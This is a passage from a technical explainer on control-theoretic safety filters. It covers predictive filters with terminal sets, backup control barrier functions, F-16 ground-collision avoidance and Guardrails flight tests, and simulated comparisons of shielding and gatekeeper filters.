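With such a set, the appended action may take the system out of T, and the N-step problem may have no solution. But the remaining N − 1 actions of the old plan still end in T. The filter therefore tries again with a horizon of N − 1 steps, then N − 2, and so on, until a full-length plan exists again or the system reaches T and the terminal controller takes over. The system satisfies its constraints throughout, even though the original problem is not recursively feasible.

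### Why the plan has to end in a terminal set

Suppose a designer leaves out the last condition and plans five steps, or 2.5 seconds, ahead. The car is 60 m from the obstacle and moving at 30 m/s. Under full braking it covers 56.25 m in that time, so the plan ends 3.75 m short of the obstacle and satisfies the remaining conditions. The solver reports success, even though the car is still moving at 15 m/s when the plan ends.

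After half a second of full braking, the car is 45.75 m from the obstacle and moving at 27 m/s. Another 2.5 seconds of full braking would cover 48.75 m, so the problem no longer has a solution. The model was right and the car followed the plan exactly, but the shift argument failed because no action can extend a plan that ends with the car moving at 15 m/s, 3.75 m from the obstacle.

A five-second lookahead would have exposed the problem because it covers the whole stop. With a terminal set, shorter plans are safe too, but they can make the filter very conservative. If T contains only states at rest, every plan must end with the car stopped. A 2.5-second plan cannot stop a car going faster than 15 m/s, so the filter never lets the car exceed that speed, even on an empty road. A larger terminal set, such as the recoverable set of the gentle backup, which brakes at 3 m/s², makes the filter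 less conservative. The table compares the two terminal sets.

| Terminal set | Highest speed at 60 m, no planning | With a 2.5 s plan | With a 5 s plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 0 | 15.0 m/s | 26.8 m/s |
| Able to stop at 3 m/s² | 19.0 m/s | 24.9 m/s | 26.8 m/s |

Here 2.5 seconds of planning close most of the gap between the gentle backup and the viability kernel, and five seconds close all of it. This is why, as Schoellig and colleagues say, the terminal set may be small and simple, such as an invariant set of a local linear controller.

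Even a small terminal set can be hard to find. *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026) notes that terminal sets are often difficult to construct for complex nonlinear systems. Another difficulty arises when the terminal set changes over time, for instance because a robot sees more of its surroundings. The old plan then ends in the old set, but the new plan must end in the new one. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that successive sets must therefore be compatible, in addition to each being invariant.

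### A model car on a race track

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, tested the filter on a 1:28 scale remote-controlled car that had to stay on a track 0.80 m wide. A motion-capture system measured the car's position, and the solver planned 60 steps (0.75 seconds) ahead, 80 times a second. The model included the nonlinear tyre forces that matter when a car corners hard.

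The terminal set contains states close to steady driving along the centre line, where a simple linear controller can hold the car, so the car does not have to stop. Tearle and colleagues computed the set for 21 values of the track's curvature, then used an optimiser to search for a state from which the car would leave the set. A thousand searches from random starting points found none, which is strong evidence that the set is invariant but not a proof.

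The check also covers only stretches of constant curvature. Where a bend begins or ends, the terminal set changes abruptly, and the guarantee does not strictly hold. They found that the controller coped with these changes in practice. They also added a small penalty on rapid changes in the controls to keep the car from switching back and forth between the driver's command and the filter's.

In the first experiment, a person drove a lap with a joystick. While they drove sensibly, the filter's commands stayed close to theirs. Then the driver deliberately failed to steer around corners and swerved towards the wall. The filter changed both steering and throttle, and the car stayed on the track.

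In the second experiment, a neural network learned to drive by imitating an expert, a predictive controller that maximises progress along the track. Between rounds of driving, the network trained on the actions the expert would have chosen in the states the car had visited. In the first round, the network tried to cut corners, and the filter intervened several times. By the fourth or fifth round, the filter made almost no major interventions.

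The experiments show that the filter can run fast enough for a car near its physical limits. They are weaker evidence of its reliability, because Tearle and colleagues plot trajectories without counting interventions and did not run the same policies on the track without the filter. They also made the track limits and the terminal condition soft constraints, which the solver may violate at a penalty, so that it would always return an answer. The recursive feasibility theorem therefore does not cover the filter they tested.

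### Disturbances with a known bound

So far, the car has always reached the state the model predicted. Suppose instead that the car can end each half-second of driving up to 0.5 m closer to the obstacle than predicted. The filter can allow for this by tightening the constraints along the plan, requiring a margin of 0.5 m at the first planned step, 1 m at the second, 1.5 m at the third, and so on.

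One step later, the third step of the old plan becomes the second step of a new one, where the required margin is only 1 m. That is 0.5 m less than before, and the disturbance has used up at most that much. So the rest of the old plan is still valid, though one step shorter, and the filter can fall back on it.

With 12 steps, the last margin is already 6 m. Feedback can slow this growth, because a controller that corrects each deviation as it appears keeps the errors from adding up. Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits at step i by the fraction

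εᵢ = ε (1 − (√ρ)ⁱ) / (1 − √ρ).

Here the designer chooses ε, and ρ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how slowly the system can correct a deviation. The margin hardly grows after the first step if ρ is close to 0, and grows almost in proportion to i if ρ is close to 1. The pendulum example uses ρ = 0.999, ε = 0.02 and 50 steps. With these values, the formula shrinks the limits at the end of the plan by about 99%. The permitted range of −90 to 190 degrees becomes roughly −1 to 2 degrees, so every plan must end with the pendulum hanging almost still.

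The filter can also learn its model from data and restrict its plans to regions where the model is accurate enough. When it had only 10 data points from around the hanging position, the filter allowed only cautious movements of the pendulum. Once it had 18,000 data points from those first runs, the pendulum could swing all the way up.

Leeman and colleagues reduce the conservatism for linear systems. Earlier filters fixed the feedback controller in advance, while theirs computes a new one with each plan. It uses *system level synthesis*, a formulation in which the solver directly determines how each disturbance affects every later state and action. The result is still a quadratic program. The terminal set must now be invariant under every disturbance within the bound so that the shift argument works for each of them.

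They compared the filters on a simple system with two state variables, similar to a spacecraft turning about one axis. The new filter's safe set was nearly as large as possible and much larger than the older filter's, and it modified unsafe actions less. But it took 65.7 milliseconds per solution on average, compared with 4.8 for the older filter. A third version computes a safe set and its backup controller in advance, so each check takes about 0.03 milliseconds, but it may intervene more often. As with the robot arm, this set does not have to be invariant, as long as the system can return to it within a fixed number of steps.

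All these proofs need a terminal set that remains invariant under the disturbances, and assuming that one exists is a strong assumption for learned models. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) proves feasibility for a filter with a neural network model, but it assumes that a suitable terminal controller and invariant set exist.

### Noise without a bound

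If the noise follows a normal distribution, it can exceed any finite margin, so the filter can make a failure unlikely at each step but cannot rule it out.

Suppose the chance of failure is one in a million per step and the filter takes 10 steps a second. In 1,000 hours it takes 36 million steps, with 36 expected failures. To keep the chance of any failure in that time below 1%, the designer would need a failure probability of about 3 in 10 billion per step. That probability depends on the extreme tail of the noise distribution, where data are scarcest.

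A stated probability can also refer to the whole run. Wabersich and Zeilinger required 95% for the pendulum, and their guarantee covers all time steps together. This is possible because the uncertainty in their model comes from unknown but fixed parameters, such as the pendulum's friction, and not from new noise at each step, which would give the system a new chance to fail each time. If the true parameters lie within the range the filter allows for, the error bound holds at every step.

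### When the solver finds no plan

In practice, the solver sometimes returns no plan. It may have run out of time or missed a plan that exists. A disturbance may have exceeded its bound, or the system may have started in a state from which no valid plan exists. The filter still has to send an action to the motors.

The simplest remedy is to continue with the last plan that worked. If the solver was only too slow and the model is correct, this keeps the full guarantee, since the rest of the plan satisfies the constraints and ends in the terminal set. The guarantee also holds under bounded disturbances if the filter applies the feedback that the plan assumed. But if a disturbance has exceeded its bound, the system is no longer where it was predicted to be, and the old actions may no longer keep it safe.

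Another option is to soften the constraints. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) describes a version with two calculations. The first finds the smallest total amount by which a plan has to exceed the limits. The second finds the action closest to the proposed one among plans that exceed the limits by no more than that total. The limits on the actions stay hard because they are physical, such as the strength of a motor. Where a valid plan exists, the total is zero and the filter behaves as before, with the same guarantee. Where none exists, the filter still returns an action, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will get back to safety. The total violation may never shrink, because it can stay the same when the filter shifts a plan that violates a limit at some later step.

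Their own proposal fixes this with two changes. They tighten the soft limits by an amount Δᵢ that grows with each planned step, and they add a penalty for plans that end outside the terminal set. The filter then computes

h(x) = min { α ξ_N + ‖ξ₀‖ + … + ‖ξ_{N−1}‖ },

where ξᵢ is the violation of the tightened limits at step i, ξ_N measures how far the plan ends from the terminal set, and α is a large weight. When a plan shifts, each violation moves one step earlier, where the limit is looser by Δᵢ₊₁ − Δᵢ, so the violation gets smaller. At the end of the plan, the designer must supply a *control barrier function*, a measure of distance from the terminal set that some available action can always reduce. Together these changes make h fall at every step until it reaches zero, and where h is zero, a valid plan exists again.

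This *predictive barrier function* guarantees that the system returns to safety if it starts within a certain region and no further disturbances occur. The return is asymptotic, so it has no guaranteed time limit, and the system may break rules in the meantime. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the method in simulation on an unstable linear system and on a car that had strayed from its lane. The car had to return to within 2 m of the centre line and 45 degrees of the right heading. In every simulated run they show, the system returned to safety.

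How useful such a guarantee is depends on the rule being broken. A car that has drifted half a metre over a lane marking can return to its lane and may have done no harm. The guarantee doesn't help the car travelling at 30 m/s when it is 60 m from the obstacle, because the optimiser can only choose how the car hits it.

### Searching by random sampling

Gradient-based solvers have trouble with constraints that have corners or jumps. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) uses random search instead. The filter predicts the state that the proposed action leads to and samples several hundred action sequences from that state. If at least one is safe, the filter approves the proposed action and stores the safest sequence. Otherwise, it takes the next action from the sequence it stored earlier and adds an action to the end of that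 sequence that keeps the system in the terminal set.

*Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* explains that sampling-based planners generally lack recursive feasibility because they may sample no feasible trajectory or combine several feasible ones into an infeasible action. For example, averaging a trajectory that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right can lead to a collision. The filter of Park and colleagues avoids both problems by always keeping one complete, checked sequence stored. Poor samples can then cause an unnecessary intervention, but not an accident.

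The proof requires every stored sequence to end in a control invariant set, which for the robot means standing still. The horizon must therefore be longer than the time needed to stop under maximum braking. The robot moves at up to 1 m/s and brakes at up to 1 m/s², so it needs up to one second to stop, and the filter looks two seconds ahead. In a second experiment, cars approach a crossing at up to 10 m/s and brake at up to 1.5 m/s², so they need up to 6.67 seconds to stop. The filter plans 67 steps ahead. If these steps also last 0.1 seconds, the horizon is 6.7 seconds, just longer than the stopping time.

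Park and colleagues also bound how restrictive the filter is. With 757 samples, an intervention implies with near certainty that at most 10% of the sequences the filter might have drawn were safe. This guarantee is modest, because a safe sequence may exist that the filter would hardly ever draw. In the robot experiment, the robot stayed safe but got stuck between obstacles when the samples clustered around a single route, and it reached its goal when they covered several routes.

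At the crossing, a neural network directed all the cars, and the filter checked the network's commands in 100 test cases for each number of cars.

| Cars | Cases with a collision, no filter | Cases with a collision, with filter | Cases in which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 21 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 38 |

With five cars, the filter intervened in 23 cases that would have ended without a collision anyway. Stopping was a safe fallback here partly because the filter controlled every car at the crossing, so no other driver could hit a stopped car.

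## One fixed recovery manoeuvre: collision avoidance on the F-16

A fighter jet's wings produce lift only while it is moving, so it cannot use stopping as a fallback. On the F-16, the pilot is the nominal policy, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) provides the backup policy. Auto GCAS monitors the terrain and the jet's path, and when it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up.

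Collisions with the ground are the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). Hard turns add to the danger because they can leave a pilot disoriented or unconscious.

Hobbs and colleagues describe such a case from May 2016, less than two years after Auto GCAS entered service on the jets. A student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A pull-up warning came on in the cockpit, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. Around the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average speed of that descent, the jet would have fallen 3,000 feet in a little over three seconds.

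The warnings and radio calls could not help because they relied on the student to act, and a backup for a human pilot has to work without any action from the pilot.

### How late the jet can pull up

The equations of motion that Singletary and colleagues use for level wings give a simple estimate of the height a pull-up needs. Let v be the speed, γ the angle of the dive, g the acceleration due to gravity and n the *load factor*, the lift as a multiple of the jet's weight. If v and n stay constant, the jet loses a height of

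(v²/g) · ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

before it flies level. At 200 m/s (about 390 knots) in a 45-degree dive, a 5 g pull-up takes about 290 m. If the jet first needs 1.5 seconds to roll its wings level, it drops another 210 m or so in that time. The recovery therefore has to start about 500 m above flat ground.

The jet also travels about 900 m forward during this recovery. In mountains, a ridge further along the path may be higher than the ground directly below the jet, so the filter has to compare each part of the predicted path with the terrain beneath it.

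Starting the recovery at 2,000 m would also prevent the crash, but fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose. Most of them would have pulled up in time, so the filter would have interrupted them unnecessarily. Waiting until the fixed manoeuvre is only just sufficient avoids most of these interruptions, but it leaves little room for error, since the aircraft descends about 70 m in half a second in this dive.

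The recovery ends in wings-level flight, which is a weaker terminal set than a parked car because higher ground may lie ahead and the fuel eventually runs out. A pilot therefore has to take over again before then. A quadrotor has an easier fallback because it can hover. Singletary and colleagues show a quadrotor stopping from over 100 km/h without crossing a virtual fence.

### Turning the backup into a number

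Auto GCAS either leaves the pilot alone or takes over completely. A *backup control barrier function* uses the same kind of prediction to calculate how much safety margin is left, so a filter can correct the nominal policy gradually. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) is a step-by-step tutorial on the method.

Let φ(t, x) be the state that the system reaches if it starts at x and follows the backup policy β for t seconds. As in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, ℓ(x) is a safety margin that is negative exactly when x breaks a rule. A second function, ℓ_T(x), is negative exactly when x lies outside the terminal set T. For a simulation that covers H seconds, the barrier function is

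h(x) = min { min over 0 ≤ t ≤ H of ℓ(φ(t, x)), ℓ_T(φ(H, x)) }.

The first term is the smallest margin along the backup's path, and the second shows whether the path ends in the terminal set. So h(x) ≥ 0 exactly when x is recoverable within H seconds. To compute h, the filter only has to simulate one fixed policy from the current state, whereas the reachability value V(x) assumes the best possible actions.

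For the car with full braking and a long enough simulation, h is d − v²/2a wherever the car can stop in time. This is the distance left after a full stop, which is 25 m when d is 100 m and v is 30 m/s.

The filter allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At h = 0 this becomes Nagumo's condition. Further inside the set, α determines how early the filter intervenes. If α(h) = 0.5h, a car that coasts at 30 m/s has to start braking 135 m from the obstacle. With α(h) = 2h it can wait until 90 m, but it then has to brake harder.

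### Why a safe input always exists

Because h is a minimum over many points, it can have kinks where it has no derivative. Chen and colleagues therefore impose the condition separately on every point of the predicted path, which is enough to ensure it for h. Write m_t for the margin ℓ(φ(t, x)) at the point t seconds ahead, and m_T for the terminal margin ℓ_T(φ(H, x)). Given a proposed action p, the filter has to

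minimise ‖u − p‖² over the available actions u

subject to

- dm_t/dt + α(m_t) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to H
- dm_T/dt + α(m_T) ≥ 0.

If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does for most vehicles and robots, this is a quadratic program.

In the first condition, each point on the path belongs to a fixed clock time. Suppose a simulation run at noon predicts that the braking car will be 40 m from the obstacle at three seconds past noon. If the car brakes exactly as simulated, the predictions for that moment and every other moment stay the same, so every derivative in the first condition is zero. The margins are not negative, because the car is in a recoverable state, so the backup's action satisfies the first condition.

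The backup's action β(x) also satisfies the second condition. As time passes, the path extends a little further at its end, where the system is already in the terminal set. The backup keeps the system there, and the designer has to choose α so that the condition holds for these states. β(x) therefore meets every condition, and it respects the actuator limits because the designer built them into β. The program always has a solution, although the solver will usually find one closer to p than β(x).

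Many earlier uses of control barrier functions lacked this guarantee, for example because the designer used the distance d as the barrier function even though it fails Nagumo's condition. According to Chen and colleagues, some designers avoided the difficulty by assuming unlimited force or direct control of the velocity. These assumptions may do little harm at low speed, but a fast car that relies on them can reach a state where no permitted action satisfies the condition.

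### Decay terms and gaps between checks

Some versions of the method measure the margins at fixed delays, such as three seconds from now, instead of at fixed clock times. The argument above then fails, because three seconds from now is always a new point on the path, and its margin can shrink even if the car follows the backup exactly.

The margin at zero seconds ahead is the current distance d, which shrinks at rate v no matter how hard the car brakes. With α(ℓ) = 0.5ℓ, the program has a solution only if v ≤ 0.5d. A car with d = 40 m and v = 21 m/s fails this condition, even though it could stop in less than 37 m.

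Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints*, found this problem in a simulation of an object that had to stay within one unit of a fixed point under a limited force. With the same α, their program had no solution at some recoverable states. When they multiplied α by a variable ω, which the solver chooses together with the action, the program had a solution at every recoverable state. For the car at 40 m, ω = 2 is enough if the car brakes fully.

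The theorem behind this remedy requires that wherever some margins have reached zero, an available action can increase all of those margins at once. If the backup already brakes fully, no such action exists, so this version needs a backup that keeps some braking power in reserve.

A computer also cannot check infinitely many points. A jet flying at 200 m/s travels 200 m between points one second apart, and a narrow ridge could lie between them. *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (2023) states one of its results for the backup only at the sampled times. Cohen and colleagues prove that finitely many points suffice if the points are close enough together and the filter requires a small extra margin at each one. Their proof assumes that the original conditions can be met with some margin and that the chosen actions stay below a known size.

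For example, if the height above the terrain can change by at most 300 m/s and the filter checks a point every 0.1 seconds, every moment is within 0.05 seconds of a check. The height can change by at most 15 m in that time, so a margin of 15 m at each point covers the gaps between checks.

### Flight tests on the VISTA

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School to test a filter of this kind, called Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 for research on autonomous flight. They believe they were the first to fly a filter based on control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Five flights covered 14 test scenarios. Guardrails can supervise an AI system in the same way as it supervises a person, but in all of these tests the nominal policy was a human pilot on board.

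Guardrails had to keep the jet between a floor and a ceiling and on one side of a virtual fence, so its backup is a level 180-degree turn rather than a pull-up. The jet turns left or right, whichever is shorter, which holds its altitude and takes it away from the fence. With a single straight fence, flying away is safe for as long as the fuel lasts. In an enclosed area, the jet would eventually reach another side, so the manoeuvre would have to end in a circle.

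The quadratic program needs to know how the whole predicted path responds to small changes in the current state. This becomes expensive for models with many state variables, and the aircraft model has eight. Guardrails avoids the calculation by mixing the two commands:

u = (1 − λ) p + λ β(x), with λ = e^(−c · max{0, h(x)}).

The constant c determines how quickly control passes to the backup. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control. At h = 0, the boundary of the recoverable set, λ is 1 and the backup has full control, which keeps the system in the set. Mixing is therefore safe here, even though averaging two safe trajectories can cause a collision, as with the sampling-based planners. The mixed command also stays within the actuator limits, because any mixture of two permitted commands is permitted.

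If the car's filter used c = 0.1 per metre, a coasting driver would feel about 0.5 m/s² of braking with 25 m to spare and about 3.6 m/s² with 5 m to spare.

During the tests, the pilots deliberately tried to break the limits.

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
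| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | Both limits held |
| Fence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | Jet turned parallel to the fence and stayed there |
| Fence and floor | Flew at the fence with the nose about 5 degrees down | Jet banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up; both limits held |
| Fence, altitude and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly, for ten minutes in one test | Fence and altitude limits held; load slightly exceeded its limit |

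Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, which is accurate for the fence and altitude limits but not quite for the load limit. Guardrails capped the commanded load at 4 g and assumed that the jet would follow the command with a short lag, but the real actuators behaved in a more complicated way and overshot. A lower cap or a better actuator model would prevent this.

They also describe several weaknesses. Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary near the floor. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the jet bounced gently up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. A stronger backup or a faster handover would reduce the bouncing, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limits. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly, so they suggest limiting its pitch and angle of attack. The model treats the jet as a point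 mass and ignores wind, so the formal guarantee does not cover the real aircraft exactly.

The flights are strong evidence that the method can run on a real jet and hold altitude and fence limits against a pilot trying to break them. They provide little evidence about steep dives near the ground, the situation Auto GCAS has to handle, because the floor was an imaginary one at 18,700 feet.

### The price of a weak backup

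The gentle backup from the first section brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 6, which doubles the stopping distance at 30 m/s from 75 to 150 m. In fog where an obstacle may appear 100 m ahead, the filter would have to limit the car to 88 km/h instead of 125, although the brakes are the same. The gentle stop also takes ten seconds instead of five, so the simulation has to cover twice the time.

Reducing the jet's pull-up from 5 to 3 g nearly doubles the height it needs, from about 290 to 560 m. The VISTA's level turn has a radius of v²/(g tan φ), where φ here is the bank angle. To turn away from a fence it is flying straight at, a jet needs at least this radius plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn.

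| Bank angle | Load factor | Turning radius at 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees | 2.0 g | 2,350 m |
| 75 degrees | 3.9 g | 1,090 m |

The steeper turn lets the pilot fly more than a kilometre closer to the fence, but it nearly reaches the 4 g limit that protects the pilot. So a designer may have good reason to choose a weaker backup.

Chen and colleagues measured the loss by comparing recoverable sets with approximate viability kernels from Hamilton-Jacobi solvers. In their first example, a car had to stay within 1.8 m of its lane's centre. A moderate steering policy gave a recoverable set clearly smaller than the kernel. With a more aggressive policy that also slowed the car to a stop, the two sets were almost identical.

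In the second example, an aircraft had to avoid another that never changed course. A simple backup that turned at the maximum rate avoided a collision from nearly every state where any policy could. Chen and colleagues fixed the other aircraft's course because their method works poorly against an adversarial opponent.

Both examples have only three state variables because the grid method could not handle many more. The backup method can handle larger systems. For a quadrotor model with 16 variables, each decision took about 33 milliseconds, most of it for the quadratic program. There was no kernel for comparison at that size, so nobody knows how conservative the filter was.

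### Enlarging the recoverable set

Even with the strongest possible backup, a filter can be too cautious because the terminal set is small or the simulation is short. In *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) compute a larger terminal set in advance. Their method uses the fact that a sum of squares of polynomials is never negative. A solver can search for such sums, and each one it finds proves an inequality for all the states it covers, without having to check them on a grid.

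The method starts with a small terminal set and its controller. The solver then looks for a larger set that contains the small one, and a second controller that steers every state in the larger set into the small set within a fixed time. On the way, the system must not leave the larger set, break a rule or exceed the actuator limits. The larger set then qualifies as a terminal set itself, with the second controller acting outside the small set and the original one inside it.

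Two simulations tested the new terminal set. The first is essentially the braking car, with a maximum deceleration of 1 unit and two seconds of prediction. At a speed of 1 unit, full braking needs a distance of 0.5, but the original filter required 2, even though its backup used the full brakes. The excess came entirely from the terminal set and the short prediction. With the new terminal set, the filter intervened later.

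The second simulation modelled the sideways motion of a quadrotor with four state variables. The nominal policy kept control slightly longer than before. Chun and colleagues describe the new recoverable sets as noticeably larger but do not say by how much. The equations of motion have to be polynomials or polynomial approximations, and Chun and colleagues leave systems with more variables to future work.

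Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, enlarge the terminal set while the system is running. Their filter stores small balls of states along backup paths it has verified. A new prediction may end in one of these balls instead of the original terminal set, because the filter has already proved that the backup can continue safely from there.

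Suppose the gentle car's filter can predict only five seconds ahead. Braking from 30 m/s, the car would still be moving at 15 m/s at the end of the prediction, so the filter would normally reject the action. It can approve the action if the prediction ends inside a stored ball around a state where the car is moving at 15 m/s with enough room to stop. This allows the filter to approve a stop that takes ten seconds without predicting more than five seconds at a time.

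The backup must carry every state in a ball into the next ball without any leaving the stored region on the way. The last ball must lie inside the terminal set or an older ball, so every chain leads to the original terminal set. Uzun and Daş prove that adding chains preserves safety and never shrinks the set. In simulation, a quadrotor completed its task with a shorter prediction than the standard method needed. The proof assumes fixed safety rules and a fixed backup, so if an obstacle moves into the path of a stored chain, the filter can no longer rely on that chain.

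The backup policy can also vary. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) uses a dynamic policy to construct the barrier function, and Uzun and Daş cite other filters that combine several backups. A filter with several backups can allow every state from which at least one of them works. This larger set is still control invariant, because the backup that works from a given state keeps the system inside that backup's recoverable set. When the filter rejects an action, it has to use a backup that passed the previous check.

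For example, full braking cannot prevent a collision if the car is travelling at 30 m/s and the obstacle is 60 m away. If the car may also steer, it can move 3 m sideways within about 46 m, assuming a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². But the filter can count this swerve as a backup only if the other lane stays clear long enough for the car to stop there.

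## Choosing when to switch to the backup: a hallway and a highway in simulation

A filter with a backup policy also needs a rule for when to switch to the backup. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three filters in simulation, giving each the same nominal policy, backup policy and terminal set. The backup control barrier function corrects the nominal action gradually. The other two filters switch completely from one policy to the other. They are model predictive shielding, which is Bastani's filter from the first section, and gatekeeper, which Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022) proposed in the paper of the same name.

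### One step or the longest possible stretch

Both switching filters test *candidate trajectories*, which follow the nominal policy for a time T_S and then the backup policy for a time T_B. A candidate is *valid* if it breaks no rules along the way and ends in the terminal set.

At each check, shielding tests only the candidate that follows the nominal policy until the next check and then switches to the backup. If this candidate is valid, the nominal policy acts until the next check. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

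Gatekeeper tests many candidates and keeps the one with the longest nominal stretch:

1. Set T_S to the longest time the search allows, T_H.
2. Simulate the nominal policy for T_S, then the backup policy for T_B.
3. If this candidate is valid, commit to it and stop searching. Otherwise shorten T_S by one step and simulate again.
4. If no T_S works, keep following the trajectory committed to earlier.

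For the car approaching an obstacle, both filters brake at the same moment, because a car that can still stop later can also stop now. The longer search helps when the backup is impossible now but will be possible later. For example, a car whose backup is a lane change can't use it until it has passed the lorry alongside it.

### The hallway

In the hallway test, a robot with a radius of 0.5 m and a top speed of 1.5 m/s has to reach a goal. An obstacle as wide as the corridor travels through it at 3 m/s and reappears at the left end each time it reaches the far end. The robot cannot outrun the obstacle or get past it, and if it stops in the corridor, the obstacle hits it. The only safe place along the way is a pocket in the side wall.

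The terminal set consists of the pocket and the goal region. If the robot is already in the goal region, the backup policy keeps it there. Otherwise, the policy drives the robot to the pocket, where it waits.

A simplified version with round numbers shows where the two switching filters differ. In this version, the goal is 9 m beyond the pocket, and the robot leaves the pocket when the obstacle is 24 m behind it. If we ignore the robot's size and the time it needs to accelerate and turn, the robot would reach the goal after 6 seconds. The obstacle would reach the pocket after 8 seconds and the goal after 11, so the trip is safe.

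Shielding lets the robot drive for 4 seconds, which takes it 6 m from the pocket and leaves it 3 m short of the goal. The shield then turns it round, because driving back takes another 4 seconds and if the robot went any further, it couldn't return before the obstacle arrives.

From the pocket, gatekeeper treats any nominal stretch of up to 4 seconds as valid because the robot can still return. Stretches between 4 and 6 seconds are invalid, but those of 6 seconds or more are valid because they end in the goal region. The search starts with the longest stretch, so it finds one that reaches the goal, and the robot drives there.

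Kim and colleagues used a search limit T_H of 10 seconds and a backup time T_B of 12 seconds, and ran each filter every 0.05 seconds.

| Filter | Time under the nominal policy | Reached the goal | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 10.3 ms |
| Shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.3 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.9 ms |

Under gatekeeper, the robot hid in the pocket the first time the obstacle passed, then left and reached the goal. Under the other two filters, it went back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. The percentages measure how rarely a filter intervenes, not how much progress the robot makes. In the simplified corridor, a shielded robot drives out for 4 seconds and back for 4, so the nominal policy has control half the time even though the robot ends up where it started.

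Gatekeeper took about eight times as long to compute as shielding because each search can cover about 200 switching times. These don't depend on each other, so a computer can simulate them in parallel. When Kim and colleagues did this, the average computation time fell to 1.3 ms with the same behaviour.

### When a check fails

Suppose the robot has been driving for 5 seconds under gatekeeper and is 7.5 m past the pocket, one second from the goal. The planner proposes a new nominal trajectory, in which the robot stops to inspect the wall. Every candidate that uses the new trajectory fails, and so does an immediate retreat, because driving back to the pocket takes 5 seconds and the obstacle will reach it in 3.

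This failed check does no harm because gatekeeper had already checked the old trajectory all the way to the terminal set. It rejects the new trajectory, and the robot drives on to the goal. Agrawal and colleagues prove safety by the same kind of induction as in the first section. At every check, the system either receives a new trajectory that is safe forever or keeps an old one that is.

If the filter had discarded the old trajectory and applied the backup policy immediately, the robot would have turned back and met the obstacle less than four seconds later. Shielding can safely apply its backup at once, as the first section showed, but with gatekeeper the robot may have to finish the nominal part of its committed trajectory before it can safely switch to the backup.

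In Kim and colleagues' summary of gatekeeper, the filter applies the backup whenever the search returns a T_S of zero. This is safe if the nominal policy is fixed and the predictions are exact, because the rest of the old trajectory is always among the new candidates. If the planner can issue a new trajectory at any time, the filter has to store the old one.

A stored plan also helps a shield when the dynamics are random. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) describes a filter that stores its current backup controller. When a learned action fails the check, the filter continues with that controller if it can still recover from the next state, and otherwise computes a new one.

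All these filters still need a valid plan at the start, because otherwise a failed check leaves nothing to fall back on.

### The highway

In the second test, a car drives along a straight 300 m road with five lanes, each 4 m wide. The nominal policy follows the centre of the car's lane at 10 m/s, and the backup policy changes to a designated lane further to the side. The car's lane and the backup lane are clear, but another vehicle is moving in the lane next to the car.

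The car did not need to change lanes, but both shielding and the barrier function made it do so. Shielding requires the lane change to still be available after every step, so the car has to change lanes before the other vehicle blocks the way. Gatekeeper certified that the car could stay in its lane for 6 seconds and change lanes afterwards, and the car went straight on.

The nominal policy was in control 60.8% of the time with the barrier function, 67.5% with shielding and 100% with gatekeeper. The car reached its goal in all three cases, so the excess caution of the first two methods led only to needless manoeuvres here. On a real road, such manoeuvres carry their own risks because the backup lane may not be as empty as assumed.

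Average computing times were 27.9 ms for the barrier function, 2.6 ms for shielding and 3.6 ms for gatekeeper. The average certified stretch was 6 seconds, equal to T_H, so the longest candidate, which gatekeeper tries first, was valid practically every time. The search therefore took little computation this time.

The hallway and highway figures each average only five trials with random starting conditions, and Kim and colleagues don't report how much the trials varied. Both tests involve situations where waiting to use the backup helps, so they illustrate the mechanism well but don't show how often it would matter in ordinary driving. Dimitra Panagou, one of Kim's coauthors, also co-developed gatekeeper.

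### Two results about when the filters intervene

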